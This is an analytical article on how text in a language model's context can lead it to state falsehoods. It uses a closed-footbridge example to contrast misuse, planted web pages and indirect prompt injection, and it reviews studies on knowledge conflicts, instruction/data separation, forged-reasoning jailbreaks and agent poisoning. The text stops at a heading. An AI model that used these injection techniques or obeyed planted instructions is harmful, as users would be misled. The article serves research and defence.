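# Manipulating a language model through its input: misinformation risk, prompt injection and ordinary misuse

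## Four ways a model can be led to say something false

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models, and people use them to look up facts as well as to write. An assistant's answer depends on the text the model receives, so anyone who controls part of that text has some influence over the answer. Ordinary misuse is when a user exploits this influence, for example by having the model write false articles to publish. A stranger can use it against the user through prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as a third party misleading the model by slipping malicious instructions into the conversation. A stranger can also publish a falsehood where an assistant is likely to find it. Telling these routes apart requires knowing what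 text the model received before it answered and who wrote it.

### What a context contains

The context is all the text a model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents. The developer is whoever builds an application on top of the model, such as a shop that runs a customer service chatbot.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes the context as a conversation made up of messages. Each message has a role, which labels its source. OpenAI writes the system messages, the application's developer writes the developer messages, and the person using the application writes the user messages. Assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs the model can call, including those that fetch web pages. The application sets each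 message's role. Software then converts the messages into tokens, units the size of a word or part of a word, which the model processes.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, makes much the same distinctions in different terms. It calls developers "operators", who write mainly in the "system prompt". "System" text therefore comes from the model's maker in OpenAI's terms, but from the developer in Anthropic's. Search results, shared documents and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", a separate category from messages sent by the people Claude acts for.

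Users do not see all of this. According to OpenAI, they typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the model's exchanges with tools, and they may not know that developer or system messages exist. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose customer service assistant is instructed not to discuss the weather. A customer who asks about a storm gets a refusal but does not see the instruction behind it. When a conversation exceeds what the model can process, ChatGPT keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

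A message's role doesn't always show who wrote it. A developer can send "assistant" messages that no model generated, and applications use the user role for whatever data they want to supply. Users also paste in other people's writing, such as an email they want summarized, and that text becomes part of the user's message.

Both companies want their models to treat third-party text differently from the user's own words. The October 2025 *Model Spec* gives tool messages and quoted text no authority, so the model should ignore any instruction it finds there unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an instruction in a shared email as information about the email, and to be more sceptical of an unreliable website than of a well-established programming tool. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully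 match the *Model Spec*. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 18, 2026 update to the *Model Spec* that, among other changes, clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

### From a question to a cited answer

Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training and what the user and developer have typed, which are little help with a question about this morning's road closures. Retrieval fetches documents from the web or a database and places them in the context. Answering from those documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its guide for website owners, Google also calls this grounding, and explains that its AI features use its ordinary search ranking to find pages, then generate a response from the information in them, with links to supporting pages.

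The process starts with a decision about whether to search. In Google's version for developers, the model analyses the user's prompt and determines whether a search could improve the answer. ChatGPT may also search without being told to, but users can turn search on manually.

Next, the system usually rewrites the user's question before sending it to a search engine. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotechnology researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that act on a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reviewing the results, may send a narrower one that names a particular drug and a conference. ChatGPT may also add details that weren't in the question, such as a city inferred from the user's internet address or, with its memory feature on, something from an earlier conversation.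 A vegan who asks for nearby restaurants could then get a search for vegan ones. Google's systems send several related queries at once, a method the company calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, Google lists possible queries about herbicides, chemical-free weed removal and prevention.

The system has to choose among the candidate pages that the queries return. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a search backend retrieves documents, a second component called a reranker scores them for relevance and credibility, and the language model writes an answer, with citations, from the selected passages. A page has to be in the search engine's index to be retrieved. Google also requires that the page be eligible to appear in its ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract shown under a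 link.

AI search platforms vary considerably in how many sources they cite. Liu and colleagues put questions about products, software, news and personal experience to ten of them. ChatGPT gave an average of 12.6 citations per question and Google's AI search gave 10.4. The Chinese assistant Qwen gave the fewest, 6.5, while xAI's Grok gave 52.2. However, earlier research reviewed by Liu and colleagues found that a system may visit pages it never cites, and that its answer may reflect the cited pages unevenly. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open a source and check that it supports the answer.

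A search agent is a system in which the model runs its own searches and writes an answer from what it finds. Some agents stop after one or two searches, while others run many more. Google's *AI in Search*, an announcement from the time of its Gemini 2.5 model, describes a feature called Deep Search that can run hundreds of searches for a single question and produce a fully cited report. Very few people who read such a report would also read all the sources behind it.

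### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading information presented as true, whatever the intent, so an honest mistake can be misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive.

Other definitions use different criteria. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder*, a widely used framework from 2017, sorts cases by harm as well as falseness. It defines misinformation as false information shared without intent to harm, and disinformation as false information knowingly shared to cause harm. A third term, mal-information, covers genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public. Claire Wardle, who wrote the framework with Hossein Derakhshan, gave a slightly different definition in 2019. According to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, she defined misinformation as false content that a person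 shares without realising that it is false or misleading. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and the book chapter *Defining Misinformation* says that not all of them share its approach.

The definitions differ in how they classify a false report that a prankster knowingly posts for fun, wishing nobody any harm. It is misinformation under the 2017 wording because the prankster means no harm. It cannot be misinformation under the 2019 wording because the prankster knows the report is false, but it is not clearly disinformation either. It is disinformation under the definitions adopted here because the prankster set out to deceive people.

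The broad definition of misinformation is practical when a language model repeats false information. Knowledge and harmful intent are hard to test for in people, and it is unclear what such tests would mean for a model. Under the broad definition, one can call a false answer misinformation without settling that question, and ask separately what the people involved knew and wanted.

### The closed footbridge

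The rest of the discussion uses an invented example in which a town council closes a footbridge for repair and announces the closure on its website. In each of the four cases below, a language model produces the statement that the bridge is open. "Deceived" refers only to people. A person is deceived if another person's deliberate act causes them to believe that the bridge is open.

#### The false notice

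A resident who knows the bridge is closed asks an assistant to write a notice announcing that it has reopened. The assistant writes one in the style of a council bulletin, and the resident posts it on a neighbourhood page.

The resident supplied the claim, knowing it was false, and the model wrote the text, but only the resident chose to publish it. Neighbours who believe the notice are deceived, even if they have never used an assistant. The model did what the resident asked, and nothing from a stranger entered the context.

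#### The private reply

Another user, who has also seen the barrier, tells an assistant to say that the bridge is open. The assistant says so. The user reads the reply and closes the window without showing it to anyone.

Here too the user supplied the claim and the model put it into a sentence. The user knows it is false and perhaps wanted to see whether the assistant would object. No one else sees the reply, so nobody is deceived. If the user later posted the reply to the neighbourhood page as news, this would become a case of the false notice.

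#### The planted page

A stranger publishes a web page claiming that the footbridge has reopened. The page reads like any local news item and contains no instruction to a model. Days later, a walker asks an assistant whether the bridge is open. The assistant turns the question into search queries and retrieves the stranger's page and perhaps others. It answers that the bridge is open, citing the stranger's page.

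The stranger wrote the false text, and the assistant repeated it in its own words. Only the stranger knows that it is false. The walker is deceived, and the assistant's developer does not know that anything has gone wrong. The stranger never interacted with the assistant or took part in the walker's conversation. Liu and colleagues assume equally little access in their model of an ordinary web publisher, who can register accounts and post on public platforms but has no access to an AI system's index, ranking or internal workings.

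The stranger's false statement is a planted claim if the stranger published the page so that a model would retrieve and repeat it. Suppose instead that a hiking club correctly wrote last year that the bridge was open, and never updated its site. An assistant that repeated that page today would give the walker the same false answer. The answer would be misinformation, but the page would not be a planted claim, because nobody set out to deceive.

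#### The planted instruction

In the last case, the stranger's page contains text telling the assistant to report that the bridge is open. The rest of the page might be an accurate guide to local walks. When the walker asks the same question, the search brings the page into the context, and the model follows the stranger's instruction.

It is harder to say who wrote the falsehood here, because the stranger wrote an instruction, which is neither true nor false. The first false statement about the bridge may be in the assistant's answer, which the model composed on the stranger's orders. The stranger knows that the bridge is closed, but the walker does not and is deceived. The *Model Spec* notes that malicious instructions can be hidden in a website, so a walker who opened the cited page to check might see no mention of the bridge. Like the planted page, the stranger's text reached the model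 in a document that the assistant had fetched itself. Because the instruction arrived this way and not in the walker's message, the technique is usually called indirect prompt injection.

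## How input text steers a model's output

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Together, these steps define a conditional distribution, p(output | input), which is the probability of each possible answer given everything in the context.

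Suppose an assistant has begun a sentence about whether a footbridge is open. Without other information, "open" and "closed" might be about equally probable. If the context includes a council notice saying the bridge is closed, "closed" should become far more probable. Sensitivity to input is not in itself a defect, because a model whose probabilities never changed would give every user the same answer to every question. But it also allows a false notice to make "open" more probable. The risk depends on how far text can shift the output and on what kind of text does so.

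### How a few sentences can bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approach the first of these mathematically. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. These aren't separate pieces of software. A model learns from many sources of text, some polite and accurate and some not, and one can write its overall distribution P as a weighted sum:

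P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and harmless, reduces α, but Wolf and colleagues assume that it does not reduce α to zero.

If a prompt is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, the ill-behaved component gains weight, and the model's next sentence is more likely to resemble what that component would produce. Specifically, the prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

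In an invented case, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. Each sentence the user adds is four times as probable under that component as under the other, so it multiplies the odds by four.

| Sentences added | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Weight of ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 : 999 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 64 : 999 | 6.0% |
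| 5 | 1,024 : 999 | 50.6% |
| 7 | 16,384 : 999 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 : 999 | 99.9% |

The first few sentences seem to have almost no effect. By the fifth, the rare behaviour is as likely as not, and by the tenth it is nearly certain. Better alignment delays this, but not by much. With a starting weight of one in a million, the behaviour would reach even odds after about ten sentences.

The main theorem in the paper generalises this pattern. It assumes that every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). It also assumes that the ill-behaved component's average score is at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first. Finally, the two components must remain distinguishable. If one draws sentences from the ill-behaved component, each must favour that component by more than a fixed amount β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio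 of probabilities. Under these assumptions, for any small number ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the invented case β is in effect log 4. With ε set to 0.1, the formula gives 7.6, so eight sentences are enough.

Wolf and colleagues also examine some common precautions. If the developer puts a protective prompt at the start of the context, the amount of text needed to overcome it grows in proportion to its length. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps less, since the extra text needed grows only with the logarithm of n. In a conversation, the model's own refusals favour the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh them.

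They tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an openly available model from Meta. Nobody can extract the true ill-behaved component from a model, so they trained a copy to behave badly as a substitute and fed sentences from it to the original. For the agreeableness trait, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the original's behaviour, which did deteriorate at roughly that length.

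### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that a prompt exists, but not that a stranger could find it. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved component. For Llama 2, sampling from a badly behaved copy of the model worked instead, but outsiders can make such a copy only if they can retrain the model.

Real sentences also do not each multiply the odds by a constant. Once a sentence has appeared in the context, both components may give a repetition of it a high probability, so repeating it would barely change the odds. The assumption that no prompt can improve the ill-behaved component is also strong. If training removed a behaviour altogether, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

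Behaviour scores suit insults better than false claims, because one can often recognise an insult from the sentence alone, while whether a claim is true can depend on facts outside it. For example, "The footbridge is open" became false when the council closed the bridge. The framework takes the correct score as given. It also covers only the model's next sentence, and Wolf and colleagues say that longer outputs would need a different scoring function.

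The main result also assumes that the adversary writes the whole prompt. This assumption fits jailbreaking, where a user tries to get output that the model was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, however, the author of a planted page usually controls only one document among several and cannot see the others.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how well prompts can steer a model's output. They borrowed from control theory, which studies how an input signal can bring a system to a desired state. Here the prompt is the input signal, and an output is "reachable" if some prompt produces it. They took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. A search program then looked for up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the most likely next token.

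The program succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were already most likely. These figures held across three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When Bhargava and colleagues drew targets from the full range of likelihoods, the success rate on Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Even so, four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

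These percentages are lower bounds, because the search may miss a prompt that works. They also apply to a single output token from small models, now several years old, and the search for longer prompts used information from inside the model. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for self-attention, the part of a model in which tokens influence one another. If the existing text pulls the output too far from the target, no prompt of a given length can correct it, although the limit loosens as the prompt gets longer.

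An ordinary web publisher can influence a model's answer with plain English text, without a search program of this kind. The model may use the text as evidence or obey it as an instruction.

### Text as evidence

Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for the facts a model stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts these stored facts. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of stating that France's capital is London and then asking a question about France. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict from one between documents in the same context. Parametric knowledge can also conflict with itself, which shows when a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question.

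Early experiments seemed to disagree about whether models follow the input text or their training when the two conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the correct name with a wrong one. Models often still gave the answer they had learned in training, about 47% of the time by one later account. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used fluent passages that argued for the wrong answer. When such a passage was the only source, models adopted its answer about 96% of the time.

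Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, later attributed the gap to coherence. If someone changes only the name of a film's director, the rest of the passage still fits the real director, and the model can detect the mismatch. A passage written around the false name has no such mismatch. This reading of the two studies is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly.

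#### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document in which they had changed the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%. The abstract gives a rate of over 60%, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 reached it.

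When the document was right and a model's own answer was wrong, the six models took the document's answer between 79% and 90% of the time. A model that ignored documents to avoid repeating false ones would lose these corrections.

Models were less likely to repeat a document's error when the error was large. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The correct figure in the dataset was 30 mg. When the document gave 45 mg, GPT-4o repeated it. When the document gave 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, the same wrong answer it had given without a document. Models were also more likely to adopt the document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

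Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four extra documents with each question. Both models adopted the false answer less often, but their overall accuracy fell.

#### Newer models

The models in *ClashEval* are now old. Jeripity Venkata tested five later ones on 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. In the simplest condition, the question came after one sentence asserting a wrong answer. In another, the model answered the question in a turn before the false sentence appeared. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata instructed the model to use its own knowledge and warned it that the document might contain errors. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the false sentence.

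| Model | False sentence, then question | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

By default, most of these models repeated the false sentence almost every time. Most were more resistant when they had answered first, especially on well-known subjects. Claude followed the false sentence 95% of the time for the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 72% for the most-viewed. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had the largest effect on Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. These three could evidently still use what they had learned but followed the input text unless told otherwise.

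The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its sentences were artificial. Without help, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct knowledge for the false sentence to override. But the models also abandoned correct answers. In a further condition, where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer before presenting the false sentence, GPT-5.5 switched from a correct answer to the false one 98% of the time, Claude 93% and Llama 57%.

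Other recent findings are less uniform. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that stronger models may check retrieved claims against their own knowledge more aggressively, so a passage that merely asserts a wrong answer works less well on them. Jeripity Venkata's figures for single sentences suggest the opposite. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) supplied facts as structured data instead of prose. The context lowered accuracy slightly on average, by 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two of the six models showed no such suppression of their own knowledge.

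The task also matters. In *Task Matters*, Jeripity Venkata, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 questions that called for its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible but false passage accompanied the questions. GPT-5.5 did far better in Jeripity Venkata's version of this task, but the two experiments used different models and materials. An instruction to rely on trained knowledge may not always work.

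Researchers have looked inside models for the parts that resolve these conflicts. Some identified attention heads, small units within self-attention, that seemed to favour either the context or the stored fact. *Memory vs. Context?* reports later work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not make a model reliably favour one source.

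For many questions, a model has no stored fact that could contradict what a document says. *ClashEval* included recent news because models could not answer questions about it properly without a document. A model trained before the council closed the footbridge has learned nothing about the closure. If it learned anything about the bridge, it learned that the bridge was open, and its parametric knowledge would then support the stranger's page. Only another document in the context, such as the council's notice, could contradict the page, and the assistant would have to retrieve it.

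### Text as instruction

The stranger's planted instruction, by contrast, only has to make the model say that the bridge is open, not persuade anyone that it is. This is possible because the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved page all reach the model in one stream of tokens.

In a model's input, special tokens called role tags mark where each part begins, such as the user's message or a tool's output. The model has to learn what these tags mean, including that a tool's output carries no authority. Nothing in the model's basic design prevents a sentence in a web page from having the same effect as a sentence from the user.

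#### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure this weakness. They imagine a model g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d, and a "probe" x, which is a small unrelated request. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

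D measures how much two distributions of answers differ, and E is an average over many examples. The probe is among the data in the first term, where the model should process it as text, and among the instructions in the second, where the model should carry it out. A model that joined its two inputs would behave the same way in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues estimate it by giving each probe a "witness", a word that should appear in the output only if the model carries out the probe. In one example, the task is to judge whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the question instead of analysing it. To calculate the practical score, they take the cases in which the witness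 appears when the probe is an instruction, and find the share of those in which it does not appear when the probe is data.

On 9,160 such examples, nine models scored between 13% and 73% without special precautions. Larger models did not score higher. GPT-4 scored 21%, below GPT-3.5 at 57%, perhaps because more capable models can do both tasks at once. A prompt that clearly marked the instructions and the data raised GPT-4's score to 95%. Further training raised the average for the seven other models from 38% to 96%, but those models then carried out legitimate probes only 50% of the time, down from 68%.

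The untreated scores may understate how well the models can separate instructions from data. The models had no separate input for data, so Zverev and colleagues put instructions in the system message and data in the user message, which developers train models to obey. GPT-4 also helped to create the examples, which may have inflated its improved score. Even with that score, it carried out hundreds of probes that the prompt had told it to treat as data. *ASIDE* (2025), which uses the same score, proposes a model architecture designed to separate instructions from data.

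#### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that role tags fail because models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, so a suitable style can outweigh the tag.

To test this, Ye and colleagues trained "role probes", simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. (Zverev and colleagues use "probe" to mean a request.) They placed the same ordinary web text inside each type of role tag. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only how the tags affected the model's internal activity. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the private reasoning some models write before they answer. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning text an 85% probability of being reasoning. When they removed all the tags, the figure was 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside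 user tags, it was 85% again, even though the tags now marked every word as the user's.

The same thing happened with other roles. Across four models, text written in a user's style received a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, even when it carried a tool tag. A command hidden in a web page is in the same position.

Ye and colleagues then attacked models with forged reasoning, text that imitates the style of a model's own reasoning and claims to justify a harmful request. In the main test they put it in the user's message, which makes this a form of jailbreaking. Six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, had almost always refused the plain requests. With the forged reasoning added, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as sensible ones.

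The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When another model rephrased them to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The classifier's probability that the text was the model's reasoning also fell, from 79% for the original forgeries to 29% for the restyled ones.

Ye and colleagues separately tested ordinary prompt injections on web pages, using an agent that had to summarise a page and could also send out a private file. A standard hidden command succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on most models, and in 26% on the small gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%.

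A further 1,000 attempts without forged reasoning used the same command but varied the text around it, sometimes adding a claim that the command came from the user. The success rate rose from 2% in the group where the classifier rated the command least likely to be the user's to 70% in the group where it rated it most likely. Because the classifier produces this rating before the model writes anything, it could in principle give a warning.

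The restyling test is good evidence that style causes the failure when the reasoning is forged. The evidence is weaker for commands in web pages, because changing the surrounding text might affect obedience for reasons other than role. The relationship still held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each version claimed. They examined the internal activity of only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

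If they are right, a model that recognised a web page as a web page would ignore the stranger's order to report that the bridge is open. It might still repeat a false statement on the same page, because retrieved text is meant to supply facts for the answer.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security specialists have seen data treated as instructions before. SQL is a language programs use to give commands to databases. A website might take the name a visitor types into a form and paste it into a command that looks up that name. In an SQL injection, the visitor types something the database treats as part of the command, which may let them copy or alter everything stored there.

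The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as data whatever it contains. Zverev and colleagues cite this history as a precedent, and hope that new architectures or training methods will bring a similar separation to language models.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers it dangerous to compare the two attacks. A database already distinguishes the commands it executes from the data it stores, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to rank instructions, or marking which text is data,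 adds the distinction to a system that was not built with it. He therefore thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

David C prefers the comparison with a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

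The SQL comparison is dangerous in practice because it encourages developers to look for a complete fix. David C warns them about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites whose owners had not dealt with the risk, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software.

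David C argues cautiously from how the models work. A future architecture could prove him too pessimistic, but the experiments so far support him. The best treatments that Zverev and colleagues tried still left some failures, even with harmless requests and no attacker. A real attacker can keep adjusting the text until something works. Ye and colleagues cite tests in which human attackers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

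Misinformation exposes another limit of the comparison. A parameterised query stops a database from executing a visitor's text, but it does not check whether the text is true. If a visitor enters a false address, the database stores it. An equally effective barrier in a language model would block the planted instruction about the footbridge but not the false sentence on the planted page, because that sentence is already data.

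## When a steerable output amounts to a misinformation risk

Anyone can get an assistant to call a closed footbridge open by telling it to. Whether a walker ends up at the barrier as a result depends on other things, such as who supplied the text that changed the answer and who read the answer afterwards. Getting from the demonstration to a misinformation risk takes an argument with five premises:

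1. Text in the context can steer an assistant's output.
2. Someone other than the reader can alter that text.
3. The resulting answer is false and looks like a normal answer.
4. Readers believe the answer or act on it.
5. More people end up misled, or more seriously misled, than would have without the assistant.

If all five premises hold, steerable assistants put people at risk of believing falsehoods. Wolf and colleagues' theorem and Jeripity Venkata's experiments make the first premise secure. But showing what a model can be made to say doesn't establish what assistants will tell people.

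The difference is easy to state with the conditional distribution p(output | input). Let F be a falsehood and x a context. The first premise says that for some x, p(F | x) is high. The share of answers that contain F is

Σ π(x) p(F | x)

where π(x) is the share of real questions that produce the context x, and the sum runs over all contexts. A context that makes F almost certain contributes nothing if it never occurs. An attacker who wants to reach strangers therefore has two tasks: to find text that works, and to get it into the contexts behind strangers' questions.

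Assistants that search the web make the second premise easy to satisfy. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) assume an attacker who only posts a forum comment or edits a wiki page that search agents often retrieve. People are also trying this outside the laboratory. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an October 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a website for a purported think tank that published a hundred "reports" in nine days as part of an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. Such reports are evidence that someone tried to alter what assistants read, but they don't show that any reader came to believe the claims.

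The third premise has two parts because a false answer can contain signs that it may be false. If the answer attributes the claim to a single unverified page or contradicts itself, the reader has a reason to check further.

### A falsehood with one reader

The private reply about the footbridge fully satisfies the first premise. It does not satisfy the second, because the only reader is the person who chose the text, or the fourth, because that reader knows the bridge is closed. Typing the sentence into a word processor would have had the same effect. Even a million users could do the same without forming any false beliefs.

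Such a demonstration still shows that the assistant does not refuse, which matters if another user wants a false notice to post. But the risk in that case comes from the posting, and one has to estimate it from the number of neighbours who would see and believe the notice.

### Two harder cases

Suppose the user takes a screenshot of the reply, crops out the instruction and posts the picture on the neighbourhood page. Neighbours see an assistant stating that the bridge is open. They may falsely believe that the bridge is open and that the assistant was answering an ordinary question. To them, the user is someone else who altered the input, so the second premise now holds, and the third and fourth may hold as well.

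When a user steers a model into making a claim and posts a screenshot of it for neighbours, steerability adds less to the risk than it seems to. The user could have edited the picture or simply written that an assistant had made the claim. The screenshot makes the claim appear to come from a source with no stake in the matter, so the danger depends on how much the neighbours trust assistants and how many of them see the post. The developer cannot remove this danger by making the model more accurate on real questions, because the user did not ask one.

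The other case is a leading question. A walker who has not heard about the closure asks which path to take now that the footbridge is open again. The assistant may accept the assumption and describe a route across the bridge. No stranger has altered the context, so the second premise is false, but the walker is misinformed anyway. The five premises therefore don't cover every way a steerable assistant can mislead people.

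The walker and the solitary user both wrote the words that steered the answer, but only the solitary user knows this. The walker takes the reply for independent confirmation. A broader second premise would therefore be that the reader does not know someone's wording has settled the answer. It would cover the leading question, the cropped screenshot and the stranger's page, but not the private reply. The narrower version remains useful for security because only it requires an attacker. Blocking strangers' text would not help the walker, who needs an assistant that questions the assumption. OpenAI's August 2026 changes to the *Model Spec* on false and unsupported premises address that problem.

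The effect of the leading question is harder to judge because the walker already thought the bridge was open. An assistant can make a person surer of a mistake without changing their mind, and an experiment that only counts changed minds would miss this. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate the strength of their beliefs from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. One of their categories, "reinforcement", covers people who already agreed with the AI and became more certain. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest overall changes in belief. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but led fewer people to reverse their position.

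### Risk as a chain

For a planted page, one can turn the premises into a rough calculation:

people misled = questions asked × chance of retrieval × chance of adoption × chance of belief − people misled anyway

Adoption means that an assistant repeats the page's claim in its answer after retrieving the page, and belief means that the reader of that answer accepts the claim. The last term is the number of people who would have believed the same falsehood without the assistant.

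In an invented case, 100,000 people each ask one question to which a planted claim is relevant. Assistants retrieve the page for 30% of the questions and repeat its claim in 40% of those answers, and 25% of the readers believe it. Before the subtraction, that gives

100,000 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3,000

The next table changes one factor at a time.

| Change to the invented case | People who believe the claim |
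|---|---|
| None | 3,000 |
| Only 100 people ask | 3 |
| Chance of retrieval falls to 0.1% | 10 |
| Chance of adoption falls to 1% | 75 |
| Chance of belief falls to 1% | 120 |

Because the factors multiply, one factor near zero removes nearly all of the risk. If assistants retrieved the page for only 0.1% of questions but repeated its claim every time they did, 25 people would believe it. An attack success rate can therefore mislead when the experimenters put the planted text into the context themselves, because it measures only adoption, not retrieval or belief.

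Zhang and colleagues separate the first two steps: the agent receives the altered text (E), and its report mentions the attacker's product or claim (M). They write the probability of a mention as Pr[M] = Pr[E] Pr[M | E]. The formula does not cover what happens once someone reads the report.

Each probability must be conditional on the step before it, as the bar in Pr[M | E] indicates. Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 questions concern a well-covered subject, where assistants retrieve the planted page 0.1% of the time and then repeat its claim 5% of the time. The other 1,000 concern an obscure subject, where the figures are 90% and 80%. About 725 answers will contain the claim, nearly all of them on the obscure subject. Averaging the retrieval and repetition rates separately over all the questions and then multiplying them would give an estimate of only about 57.

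The subtraction can even reverse the result. If ordinary search results would have led 1,800 of the 100,000 people to the same false belief, the assistant has added 1,200. If they would have misled 4,000, the assistant has reduced the total by 1,000, perhaps because it ignored the planted page more often than readers would have. A count of people also leaves out how much the false belief harms each of them. Three thousand walkers who turn back at a barrier have each lost an hour or so, while thirty patients who take the wrong dose of a drug may be in danger.

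A search counts toward the first factor only if an assistant answers it. Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above some of its search results, and where it shows none, that product cannot misinform the searcher. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and received a summary for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those worded as questions. Summaries were noticeably less common for politically sensitive topics. In an earlier and differently chosen set of queries, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found summaries for 51% of health queries and 1% of queries that mentioned Covid.

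### How often readers open the sources

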